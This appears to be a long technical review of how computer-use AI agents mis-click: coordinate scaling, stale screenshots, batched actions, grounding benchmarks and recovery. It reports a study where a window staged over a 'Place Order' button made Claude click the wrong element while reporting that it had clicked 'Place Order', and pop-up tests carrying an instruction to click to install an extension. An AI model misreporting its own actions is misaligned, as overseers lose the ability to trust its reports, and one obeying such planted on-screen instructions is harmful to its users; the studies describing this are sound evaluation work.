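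The tool version dated August 2026 no longer takes the display size as an input. Every coordinate refers to the screenshot that the program returned, and the servers reject an oversized screenshot with an error message. The error interrupts the task but alerts the developer to the problem, whereas a silently shrunken screenshot can lead to plausible clicks in the wrong places. The program still has to scale the coordinates back itself, and the developer gets no warning if it doesn't.

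The new version leaves other ways to confuse the frames. After the model zooms in on part of the screen, its coordinates still refer to the full screenshot, not the enlarged image. A developer can also give Claude a separate tool for web pages, which uses its own frame. If the program passes a click from the web tool to the code that controls the desktop, the click will probably land in the wrong place.

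Scaling errors are easier to reproduce than timing errors because a program with the wrong conversion misplaces the same click by the same distance every time. A few test clicks near the bottom right of the screen should therefore reveal the problem.

### The screen changes before the click arrives

The real screen keeps changing while the model works out its answer. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and measured the delay between capturing each screenshot and sending the resulting click or key press. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. This is a small sample from one model, but Xu cites a similar range, 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, from earlier research on Android phones.

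Xu tested this effect by making another window appear over a "Place Order" button one second after each screenshot. Claude clicked the new window in all 45 trials and consistently reported that it had clicked "Place Order". In a separate test, a small notification appeared in a corner of the screen, away from the target, and none of the 45 clicks landed on it. So a change on the screen is dangerous mainly when it affects the spot the agent is about to click.

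Xu staged these changes to study deliberate attacks, but ordinary websites produce similar ones. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads over part of the page a moment after the normal reading view appears. A click aimed at the original content can then open the advertiser's page. A person would probably notice the advertisement and wait, but an agent working from the earlier screenshot cannot see it.

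Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, call such an action stale and define it as follows:

$$v(a_k, o_k) > v(a_k, s(t_k^{\text{act}}))$$

Here *a<sub>k</sub>* is the agent's action at step *k*, *o<sub>k</sub>* is the screenshot it was based on, and *s*(*t<sub>k</sub>*<sup>act</sup>) is the screen when the program carries out the action. The function *v* is 1 if the action is valid on a given screen and 0 otherwise. The inequality therefore holds only when the action was valid on the screenshot but no longer valid when the program carried it out.

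*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that timing alone can cause a miss. Chen and Wang checked that each agent could do a task when the screen stayed unchanged until it acted, which rules out poor aim. In one task, the agent had to click a "Continue" button on a form, but two seconds after the page appeared, a banner opened above the button and pushed it down. Qwen3.8-27B was still working out its answer at that point, and its original click missed the button in all 100 trials. In the paper's illustrated example, the click landed on the banner.

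The researchers then kept the model's decision to click "Continue" but took the button's position from a newer screenshot, without calling the model again. All 100 clicks hit the button. The model had chosen the right action, and only the position was out of date.

Another task used a balloon drifting across the screen. At 2 pixels per second every click hit, and at 4 every click missed. In one illustrated run at a higher speed, the click landed 84 pixels from the balloon. Asking the model to look again did not help, because the second answer took time too. At 2 pixels per second, where all 100 clicks had hit, the extra delay made all 100 miss. Starting again worked well only when the screen had settled. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed still, 99 of 100 clicks hit.

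These tasks show that stale clicks can happen, but not how often they happen in everyday use. Chen and Wang chose when the banner would appear, and few real buttons drift steadily across a page.

Jiang and colleagues tested a wider range of changes with 10 open-source agents, using nine web pages they had built and five real websites. All 10 agents failed on at least one type of change. The outcome depended more on how an agent specified its click than on how it read the page. Agents that clicked by coordinates failed when the layout shifted. Agents that identified a button through the page's code often succeeded, because the software could find the button after it had moved. If the button had disappeared, their action usually failed without pressing anything else. The agent Midscene read the page's code but clicked by coordinates, and it also failed on layout shifts.

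Finding the button again does not help if the effect of clicking it has changed. In one test, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The price rose from $500 to $700 between the agent's look and its click, but the button stayed in the same place. A click on that button hits its target, so it is not a mis-click, but it still makes a purchase the user did not want.

An agent can also take its screenshot before the page has finished reacting to the previous click. It may then aim at a button that moves as the rest of the page loads. Most agents try to avoid this by waiting for a fixed time after each action. Su and colleagues found that this wait ranged from 0 to 10 seconds in the official agent scripts for OSWorld. A longer wait makes it less likely that the agent captures a half-loaded page, but it slows down every step.

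### Several actions from one screenshot

Current Claude models often return several actions in a single reply. In an example from Anthropic, Claude clicks at (640, 60), types "pictures of cats" and takes a screenshot. This saves time because the program does not have to call the model after each action. At the average delay Xu measured, returning three actions in one reply would save about 13 seconds.

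A mis-click is risky because later actions depend on earlier ones. The command to type contains the text but does not name a field, so the text goes to whatever the click selected. If the click misses the search box, the text may go nowhere or into a field that was already selected. Suppose the click lands in a chat box beside the search box. The mis-click itself only puts the cursor in the wrong field, but if the agent then types "pictures of cats" and presses Enter, it sends the search query as a message.

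When a model sends several actions together, it sees the result only after the program has run the whole sequence. If it sent them one at a time, it could check the screen after the click and detect that the wrong field was active.

Anthropic tells developers to stop a sequence of actions as soon as one fails. Its sample code does this, but treats an action as failed only if the software raises an error. A click on the wrong control raises no error, so any typing that follows goes ahead. A single reply from Claude can complete a process of several steps, so if developers ask a person to approve important actions, Anthropic advises making that check before each action in the sequence. Developers can also restrict Claude to one action per reply.

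Sending actions together also makes stale clicks more likely. The agent chooses all the actions from the same screenshot, but the layout can change before the later ones run, sometimes because of the agent's own clicks. A click that opens a menu may push the next target down the page. Anthropic's sample code pauses for half a second after a click, for applications that need time to respond. On a slower page, the next key press could still arrive before the right field is ready.

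These failures are hard to diagnose afterwards. *Tactile* (2026), a paper on how agents control computers, points out that a screenshot usually does not show which control will receive the next key press. The saved images may therefore not be enough to tell whether a step failed because of an old screenshot, a conversion error or text typed into the wrong field.

### Pop-ups, resolution changes and accidental touches

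*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on OSWorld's 369 tasks under nine kinds of everyday disturbance, including pop-ups, a change of resolution and an accidental touch of the mouse. The table gives task completion rates for three of the nine models.

| Model | No disturbance | Pop-ups | Resolution change | Accidental touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.21% | 10.28% | 11.69% | 22.54% |
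| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.38% | 15.51% | 14.32% | 14.44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8.11% | 5.20% | 6.98% | 4.61% |

Pop-ups more than halved the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model trained on user interfaces. In one example, the model clicked the pop-up even though its real target was fully visible. The researchers drew the pop-up onto the screenshot before the model received it, so the experiment did not test timing. By default, the pop-up also contained an instruction to click a particular point to install an extension. The result is therefore better evidence of how easily a misleading message distracts a model than of what happens when a window opens at a bad moment.

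The effect of the resolution change is also hard to interpret. The researchers halved each screenshot's width and height and report that clicks then missed their targets. Their published procedure doesn't include a step to scale the coordinates back to the full screen, so the drop in success could come from lost detail, unscaled coordinates, or both.

For the accidental touch, the test program pressed a randomly chosen button at the third step, as if someone had bumped the mouse. UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost less than two percentage points, but the larger UI-TARS-72B-DPO lost almost eight. Agents often treated the change as a result of their own action, or switched to whatever menu had opened.

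These figures measure completed tasks, so they do not show how many clicks went wrong. The nine models are also old. Even without disturbances, each completed less than a quarter of the tasks, whereas the agent that Su and colleagues tested in November 2026 completed 66.3% of 100 tasks from a revised version of OSWorld. A stronger agent may cope better with pop-ups, but it still cannot react to one that opens after its last screenshot.

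Someone who alters the screenshot can also displace a click. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) found that small changes to the pixels pushed the answers of two open models off target in 75.07% and 72.93% of cases, including some answers that the software could not read as coordinates. Their method needs full access to the model's internal workings, so the result does not show that the same changes would work against closed models such as Claude or GPT.

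## How often do current models miss, and what do they hit instead?

The most accurate model now misses about one target in 14 on ScreenSpot-Pro, Li and colleagues' test of single clicks in professional software. The scores below come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. The models had no extra tools, such as one that enlarges part of the image.

| Model | Accuracy | Misses in 1,581 clicks |
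|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | about 115 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | about 201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | about 365 |

The Claude score comes from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so the best models may already be better than the table shows.

These rates apply to unusually small targets. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B hits 54.7% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro but 83.7% of those in MMBench-GUI L2, a broader test that covers several kinds of device. GPT-6 Astra misses 7.3% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro and probably misses ordinary buttons less often too. Accuracy scores don't show what a model clicked instead when it missed.

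### Where wrong clicks land

The most detailed evidence comes from the *ConClick* study of October 2026. Zhang and colleagues ran ten open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five sets of screenshots and collected 161,640 clicks. The sets were ScreenSpot-Pro, MMBench-GUI L2, two more tests of desktop software (UI-Vision and OSWorld-G) and 5,000 examples from Click100K.

The researchers used a program called OmniParser-v2 to locate the text and icons in each screenshot, so they could sort wrong clicks into those that hit another element and those that hit the background. They also drew an area around each target, three times the target's width and height. They counted misses inside this area as near and misses outside it as far.

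On the invoice page from the first section, "Review details" is 140 pixels wide and 36 high. Its near area is therefore 420 by 108 pixels and covers most of "Pay now".

| Class of miss | Example on the invoice page |
|---|---|
| Near background | (588, 742), in the gap between the buttons |
| Near element | (604, 742), just inside "Pay now" |
| Far element | (730, 742), at the far end of "Pay now" |
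| Far background | an empty part of the page well away from the buttons |

"Far" can be a short distance. For a checkbox 16 pixels square, a click 25 pixels from the centre is already a far miss.

Across the five sets, the share of misses that landed on another element ranged from about 74% to 88%. For individual models on each set, it ranged from 64% to 95%. Far-element misses were the largest class in all 50 combinations of model and set.

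Even a random click will often hit an element, so Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of the screen outside the target that other elements covered. A random click in that area would have hit an element 23% to 39% of the time, depending on the set, while the median model's misses did so 74% to 89% of the time.

This comparison rules out random clicking as the explanation, but not poor aim. Designers group controls in toolbars, so a model that aimed at the right icon and missed by 30 pixels would also hit another icon more often than a random click would. A stricter baseline would use clicks at random offsets from the real target.

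OmniParser's boxes include text as well as icons, so a click on a plain label counts as hitting an element even if it does nothing. The proportion of misses that press a working control is therefore probably lower than 74% to 88%. Undetected buttons could cause an error in the other direction, because clicks on them count as background. Two annotators checked the detections on 100 screenshots, and in 87 of the screenshots no more than 5% of the detected elements were false. They did not count the elements that OmniParser had failed to detect.

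Two further checks support the basic finding. Annotators reviewed 100 clicks that the software had classed as wrong and agreed that 92 were. The researchers also asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to review 500 cases in which a model had clicked an element other than the official target, and to say which of the two fitted the instruction. It chose only the official target in 94% of cases. In the other 6%, the official target was wrong, both elements were acceptable, or neither was.

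### Small slips and wrong choices

Most misses fell outside the near area, but that area is a tiny part of the screen. To compare the two regions fairly, Zhang and colleagues calculated a ratio of densities:

$$R = \frac{e/a}{(1-e)/(1-a)}$$

Here *e* is the share of misses inside the near area and *a* is the share of the screen that area covers. If the near area covers 1% of the screen and contains 20% of the misses, *R* is about 25, so a patch of screen near the target receives about 25 times as many wrong clicks as a patch of the same size elsewhere.

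The researchers repeated the calculation for areas from two to five times the target's width and height. The ratio was at least 2.70 in all 200 combinations of model, set and area size. A wrong click is therefore more likely to hit a "Delete" button right beside the target than one on the other side of the screen, even though most wrong clicks land further away.

Different models also tend to click the same distractor. Among the examples that at least two models got wrong, 55% to 79% had a distractor that two or more of them clicked. Among those that at least five models got wrong, 13% to 28% had one that five or more clicked. The first range is weaker evidence of a shared tendency, because many models got some of those examples wrong, which made it more likely that two would click the same distractor. Agreement among five is harder to explain by chance, since a screen may hold dozens of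 elements.

Such agreement suggests that many distractors are plausible answers and that the models are choosing the wrong element, rather than identifying the right one and missing it. Shared training may also contribute. UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B, for example, both derive from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Either way, agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a click is right than it would be if their errors were independent.

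### Why accuracy is a poor measure of danger

Zhang and colleagues measure the more dangerous kind of miss as the share of all clicks that land on a wrong element. The table shows this share for ScreenSpot-Pro. The last column gives the remainder, including any answers the software could not read.

| Model | Hits the target | Hits another element | Other misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.7% | 33.0% | 17.3% |
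| GUI-Libra-8B | 54.8% | 38.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.7% | 33.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with the ConClick methods | 72.4% | 25.9% | 1.8% |

GUI-Libra-8B is more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5-7B but also hits the wrong element more often, so a developer who chose between them by accuracy alone would get more unwanted clicks.

The researchers ranked nine models by accuracy and by wrong-element clicks, then compared the two rankings using a measure that runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The result was −0.88 on MMBench-GUI L2 and −0.82 on OSWorld-G, where the more accurate models usually hit fewer wrong elements. On ScreenSpot-Pro it was only −0.12, so accuracy there gave almost no indication of which models hit fewer wrong elements. The sample was small, and the models' accuracies on ScreenSpot-Pro all lay between 44% and 55%. A comparison that included GPT-6 Astra would probably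 show a stronger relationship.

Accuracy also varies with the type of software. In computer-aided design programs, GUI-Actor-7B hit the target with 31% of its clicks and another element with 52%. In office programs, it hit the target with 61% and another element with 28%.

The last row of the table shows how a model's misses can change as it improves. With the ConClick methods, which train the model to tell targets from distractors and then have it look again before clicking, Qwen3-VL-8B gained almost 18 percentage points in accuracy. Wrong-element clicks fell by only 8 points, and the rest of the gain came from fewer clicks on the background and fewer unusable answers. Wrong-element clicks made up 75% of the original model's misses and 94% of the improved model's. The misses that remain after further training may therefore be mostly wrong-element clicks, the more dangerous kind.

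If 74% to 88% of GPT-6 Astra's misses landed on other elements, a range extrapolated from much smaller models, it would hit a wrong element with five or six of every 100 clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro. Some of its apparent misses may be faults in the test. If 6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong-element clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro involved a doubtful official answer, as in the Gemini review, those doubtful items would make up about 2% of the whole test. They could account for up to 2 of the 7.3 percentage points that GPT-6 Astra lost.

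The wrong-element rate is better seen as an upper limit on how often a missed click could activate a consequential control, because most controls in a program such as AutoCAD open a menu or select a tool. Zhang and colleagues did not record which elements would have committed the user to anything, so none of these figures is a rate of unintended payments or deletions.

### Instructions that mention a landmark

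People often identify a control by its position, as in "the button to the right of Save". *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, August 2026) tests whether models can find controls described this way. The test has 497 pairs of items. Both items in a pair use the same screenshot and landmark, but the relation changes, for example from "above" to "below". This changes the correct element, so a model that clicks the same spot both times gets at most one item right.

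The pairs cover seven relations, including position, containment, alignment and order in a list. Of the 994 items, 290 use real desktop screenshots and 704 use simple screens that the researchers generated. They tested nineteen models, the commercial ones in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, hitting the target on 31.3% of all items, followed by GPT-5 with 26.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, reached 22.0%.

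Jahin and Parvez then checked whether each click had hit the target, the other element of the pair, or neither. The table combines the results for all 19 models, leaving out the few answers without readable coordinates.

| Relation | Target | Other element of the pair | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% |
| Above or below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% |
| Left or right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% |
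| Nearest or farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Visible or partly hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% |
| Same row or same column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% |
| Inside or outside | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% |

The main problem was finding either of the two candidate elements. Accuracy rose sharply for most of the models that were retested with both candidates marked on the screenshot. When a click hit one of the two, it was the correct one about 90% of the time for "left or right", "above or below" and "nearest or farthest", but only about half the time for "inside or outside" and "visible or partly hidden". On the 185 items that human reviewers had approved, Claude Opus 4.7 hit one of the two candidates 62 times, and 60 of those clicks were correct. Almost all of its other answers were somewhere else on the screen.

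The test records the boxes of only two candidates, so "neither" includes clicks on any other element as well as clicks on the background. Some of these clicks landed on or near the landmark itself. This happened in 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's. The error is a safety concern because a model told to "click the button to the left of Delete" may click "Delete".

Jahin and Parvez also interpret the misses on their generated screens as slight imprecision, because 60% to 76% of clicks there passed a looser test, which accepts any click within two target diagonals of the target's centre. The median target on these screens fills 1.3% of the image. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, a square target of that size would be 164 pixels on a side, and the test would accept clicks up to 464 pixels from its centre. A click could land several buttons away and still pass, so passing is weak evidence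 that a model nearly hit the target.

Ambiguous instructions may cause some of the failures. On a full screen, several controls can share a row with "Paste", but the test accepts only one. The human reviewers judged 185 of 196 instructions clear, but they were choosing between two marked boxes, which is much easier than searching the whole screen. Their accuracy of 96.9% is therefore not a fair standard for the models.

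These results are compatible with a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro because they come from different models and different items. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, the strongest models in GUI-PRIMITIVES, are older than those in OpenAI's table. The researchers also used a short prompt that asked only for coordinates, and every instruction depended on a landmark. Ten of the models were also tested on ScreenSpot-Pro, and those that did well on one test tended to do well on the other (a rank correlation of 0.74). GPT-6 Astra would therefore probably score above 32% on GUI-PRIMITIVES, but the margin can't be estimated from only ten models, none of them near its level.

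Screenshot resizing is another reason to be careful with old scores for commercial models. Jahin and Parvez found that OpenAI's and Google's servers, like Anthropic's, shrank large screenshots without notice. The coordinates in about 1,500 of GPT-5's 1,581 answers on ScreenSpot-Pro needed rescaling, as did those in 1,297 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Before the correction, every click on the very large screenshots missed its target. Researchers who overlooked the resizing would have blamed the models for a fault in their own software.

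### The same page with different wording or zoom

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compares how models perform when instructions name the target and when they use a landmark, a comparison missing from GUI-PRIMITIVES. The researchers took 390 clicks on archived web pages and wrote both kinds of instruction for each, such as "Click on 'Submit' button" and "Click on the button above 'Email'". They also rendered each page in four versions: the original, one at 70% zoom, one with new styles and reordered buttons, and one with smaller text. A person checked every item and rejected any with an ambiguous instruction or a misplaced box.

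The three models all derive from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and differ only in their later training.

| Model | Target named | Landmark | Target named, 70% zoom | Landmark, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 84.9% | 29.6% |

On the original pages, describing the target by a landmark instead of by name lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 percentage points. The page and the target were the same, so the wording caused the drop. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had far more training on user interfaces than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It was better at finding targets by name but worse at finding them by landmark, so training on interfaces does not improve every kind of clicking.

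With landmark instructions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 45.0% of the targets on the GUI-Perturbed web pages but only 2.8% on the real desktop screenshots of GUI-PRIMITIVES. The desktop targets may be smaller and the relations harder, but the size of the gap suggests that the very low scores in GUI-PRIMITIVES depend heavily on its particular items. Fifteen of the 19 models in GUI-PRIMITIVES also did better with "left of" than with "right of", whereas the models in GUI-Perturbed did better with "right".

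Zooming out to 70% lowered the models' scores by 3 to 8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues argue that the models had memorised where elements usually appear, which would explain the clicks observed where the target had been at full size. But zooming out also cuts a target's area by about half, and smaller targets are harder to hit, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop comes from memorisation.

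Restyling the pages had little effect on average accuracy, but many individual results changed. In 4,680 comparisons with the original pages, 378 hits became misses and 320 misses became hits. So a developer who has tested an agent on one version of a website can't assume the same clicks will work after a redesign, even if the agent's overall score stays the same.

Wang and colleagues also describe what the models hit by mistake. In some cases a model clicked the words "First Name" instead of the field below them. In others it mistook a pale button for a search box, or confused the formula bar in Google Sheets with the browser's search bar. The elements in each pair look alike or share the same text but do different things.

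### Clinical software

Medical imaging programs combine many of these difficulties, such as dense toolbars, small icons and specialist terms. *MedSPOT*, by Shakeel and colleagues, contains 216 tasks from ten such programs, with 597 annotated screenshots. Most tasks need two or three clicks. Scoring stops at the first miss because a wrong click in real software would change what appears next.

GUI-Actor did best, hitting the first target in 65.0% of tasks and completing 43.5% of them. Qwen3-VL-8B hit the first target in 63.0% of tasks and completed 35.0%. GPT-5 hit it in 16.5% and completed 2.8%. GPT-5's results would be too low if its screenshots were shrunk, a problem Jahin and Parvez found. GUI-Actor's may be slightly too high, since the scoring gives some tolerance to models that select a patch of the image instead of an exact point.

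The study also classified each model's first miss in every task. Of GPT-5's 207 misses, 97 were "toolbar confusion", 67 were far misses and only 3 were near misses. Most of the other models also had few near misses. Another 27 of GPT-5's errors are in a separate class for small targets, and some of those clicks may also have landed close to the target. Even so, the pattern resembles the ConClick results: in a crowded interface, wrong clicks mostly land elsewhere on the screen, often on another tool.

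One of the tasks asks the model to delete a selected study, meaning a patient's set of images, in DICOMscope. GUI-Actor made all three clicks correctly. GPT-5 missed the first, and UI-TARS-1.5 and CogAgent both confused toolbar items on the second. The test shows that models struggle with clinical interfaces, but they were working from recorded screenshots, so no patient's images were at risk.

Accuracy varied widely between programs. Averaged over the models, task completion was 30.4% in ITK-SNAP, which has a relatively uncluttered layout, and 5.8% in RadiAnt. A model's score in one program is therefore a poor guide to its score in another, even within the same field. The models in OpenAI's table would probably do much better, but MedSPOT did not include any of them.

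### Is clicking a solved problem?

On 6 September, Furze (2026) argued in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had solved computer use "for the most part". Furze is an author and consultant who regularly lets Claude operate his browser to manage his website, update course materials and do business administration. He bases his claim on this experience and on how far the agents have come since 2024. The claim is about finished work, which agents can complete despite a few misses, rather than single clicks.

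Anthropic, whose model Furze uses, is more cautious and warns against unsupervised tasks that need perfect precision. It gives no error rate. The same page covers models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, so the warning is not a measurement of the newest ones. A company also has good reason to be careful about what it promises customers.

Furze and Anthropic apply different standards. The recent scores are consistent with Furze's view for work such as updating a website, where a person can usually see a wrong click and correct it. They support Anthropic's view for tasks in which every click must be right, because GPT-6 Astra still misses about one small target in 20 even if doubtful test items account for 2 percentage points of its misses. OpenAI's table does not show whether the missed clicks landed on empty background or on a working button.

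## How does a mis-click affect the rest of a task?

An agent that fills in a form or rearranges a spreadsheet may click dozens of times, and each click is another chance to miss. If every click has the same probability *p* of hitting its target, and one miss does not make another more or less likely, the chance of making *n* clicks without a miss is:

$$P_{\text{no miss}} = p^{\,n}$$

At 98% accuracy per click, the chance of 50 clicks without a miss is about 36%. At 99%, it is about 61%.

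| Accuracy per click | 10 clicks | 50 clicks | 200 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.7% | 47% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The top row uses GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on the small targets of ScreenSpot-Pro. Some tasks need more than 50 clicks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per task, and clicks made up 27.4% of actions across the models studied. If Opus 4.7 clicked at that rate, it made about 87 clicks per task, and even with 99% accuracy it would have a 42% chance of completing that many clicks without a miss.

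### Why real tasks depart from the formula

Agents often do better than this on real tasks, partly because most buttons are larger than the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro. They can also avoid clicking by working through code, files and direct connections to other software, which took up 78% of GPT-5.5's effort in OSWorld 2.0.

An agent can also correct a miss. If it repairs a share *r* of its misses, the chance of finishing with none left uncorrected is:

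$$P_{\text{none left}} = \left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

An agent that clicks with 98% accuracy and repairs none of its misses has a 36% chance of getting through 50 clicks without an unrepaired miss. Repairing half of its misses raises that chance to 61%, the same as for an agent with 99% accuracy that repairs nothing, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. Better recovery can therefore help more than better aim, provided that the misses are repairable and the agent has time to repair them.

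The formula also ignores that misses tend to repeat on the same element. Suppose a model can never hit 2% of controls but always hits the rest, so its average accuracy is still 98%. A task with 50 clicks spread over ten controls would avoid the problem controls 82% of the time, compared with the 36% success rate the formula gives. In the other 18% of tasks, the agent would miss the problem control however many times it tried.

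Results from tasks of different lengths suggest that failures cluster. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) built computer tasks by chaining together one to six short subtasks. The table compares the success rate of GPT-5.1, running in software that added planning and self-checking, with the rate expected if each subtask had an independent 62% chance of success.

| Subtasks | Actual success | Expected if independent |
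|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% |
| 4 | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | 16% | 9% |
| 6 | 14% | 6% |

As tasks got longer, the success rate fell faster than expected at first, then levelled off. This would happen if some long tasks contained nothing the agent found difficult while others contained an obstacle it could not get past. The evidence is rough because the failures include bad plans as well as mis-clicks, and the samples were small, with about 50 tasks at each length.

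### What can follow a miss

A mis-click does the least harm when it lands on empty background and changes nothing. The next screenshot looks the same, and the agent loses one step if it tries again. The harm is greater if the agent assumes the click worked and moves on.

A mis-click can also cause a visible detour, such as an unwanted dialog or web page. In their 2024 OSWorld study, Xie and colleagues published the code that a GPT-4V agent wrote when asked to reduce an image's brightness in GIMP, a photo editor. The agent guessed where "Brightness-Contrast" was in the menu by allowing 28 pixels for each entry. It opened the Shadows-Highlights dialog by mistake and cancelled it, then did the same with Exposure, Color Balance and Color Temperature. It never reached the right dialog, so it failed the task. The OSWorld researchers attribute this failure to poor knowledge of GIMP, but the code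 names the correct menu entry, so at least part of the problem was aim.

Other agents could not get back to the earlier page at all, including one that clicked a "favorite" button on Nike's website instead of opening a product category. Stray windows can be just as disruptive. OSWorld reports that success fell by roughly 60% to 80% when windows were moved, shrunk or covered in 28 tasks that agents had handled fairly well.

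A silent change is harder to detect because the screen may show little or no sign of it. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, describe the state of a computer at time *t* as:

$$s_t = (v_t, h_t, p_t, r_t, c_t), \qquad o_t = R(s_t)$$

Here *v* is what the screen shows, *h* is hidden application state such as selected text or clipboard contents, *p* is saved files, *r* is the condition of running programs and *c* is the context of the task. The agent receives only *o*, a screenshot that the function *R* produces from the full state. Two different states can produce almost identical screenshots. For example, screenshots of a saved and an unsaved document may differ by one character in the title bar.

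If an agent clicks one column too far to the right in a spreadsheet, the only visible change is the outline around the selected cell, but the next number the agent types replaces whatever that cell contained. If the agent then saves the file and carries on, later calculations may use the wrong number. Some changes that are hard to notice also cannot be undone.

Finally, a mis-click can lead to a loop. *AgentSynth*, by Xie and colleagues, found that agents often identified the right element, missed it, and then repeated the same wrong click several times. This is probably because, when a click has no visible effect, the model receives nearly the same screenshot with the same goal, so it tends to choose nearly the same point. An agent can escape by trying another method, such as a keyboard shortcut, but it first has to recognise that the click is failing.

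### How often agents recover

Early agents recovered poorly from mis-clicks. In a sample of 550 failed runs from the original OSWorld experiments, inaccurate mouse clicks were the most common error, appearing in more than 75% of the runs. The agents often set out a correct plan in their code comments, but their clicks failed to carry it out. Many clicked repeatedly around a target, or opened something unintended and could not get back. They had at most 15 steps per task, so a few failed attempts could use up much of the limit. The best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for people.

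The 75% figure is the share of failed runs that contained a bad click. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, so mis-clicks caused fewer than three-quarters of the failures.

In a more recent study, *MatToolBench*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on materials science software and then inspected runs by one of them, ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8. In about 30% of the inspected runs in graphical programs, the model made at least one grounding error, meaning it chose a sensible action but clicked the wrong control. It corrected itself in half of these runs, but in the other half it went off course and never recovered.

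A mis-click derailed roughly 15% of the inspected runs. The model completed 24% of the graphical tasks, so if the inspected runs were typical, most of its failures had some other cause. The researchers also describe agents that stopped too early or lacked specialist knowledge. Newer models may recover from mis-clicks at a different rate.

The same figures show how unevenly misses are distributed. Doubao-seed-1-8 averaged 39 steps per graphical task. If its errors had been independent, a 30% chance of at least one error in 39 steps would mean about one error every 110 steps, and runs with many errors would be extremely rare. Yet in one run, the agent was supposed to arrange two spectra for comparison in Avantage, a program for analysing the surfaces of materials, but kept clicking toolbar icons that resembled the one it needed. Each mis-click opened a new data grid. By step 40 there were 19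 grids, and the agent still hadn't selected both spectra when it ran out of steps at 50.

That run combined a visible detour with a loop. Each new grid was evidence that the click had gone wrong, but it also cluttered the screen.

### What current scores show about recovery

Agents now do far better on the kind of task they failed in 2024. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results for a corrected version of OSWorld, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4% in August. An agent that could also run code reached 90.2%.

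A version of Fable 5 hit 87.3% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro. If OSWorld's targets were equally hard and every miss ruined the task, the agent would complete a ten-click task only 26% of the time. The actual OSWorld score is much higher, so the targets are easier, the agent avoids or corrects misses, or some combination. The score alone doesn't show which.

Results with different step limits offer another clue.

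| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 percentage points when its limit rose from 15 steps to 100, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B gained only 3. Extra steps let an agent repair mistakes, but they also let it finish tasks that need more than 15 steps even without mistakes, so the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only partial evidence of recovery. The small gain for UI-TARS-1.5-7B shows more clearly that extra steps rarely saved a run that was already failing.

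Longer tasks remain much harder. In June 2026, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. A task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent must pass all of them to complete it. An agent with an independent 98% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete 58% of tasks with 27 checkpoints. In the study's analysis by task length, no model completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

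By September, OpenAI had reported partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores come from a newer version of the test and cover only tasks that work without internet access, so the rise from 54.8% may overstate the improvement. Partial scores also do not measure how many tasks the models finished.

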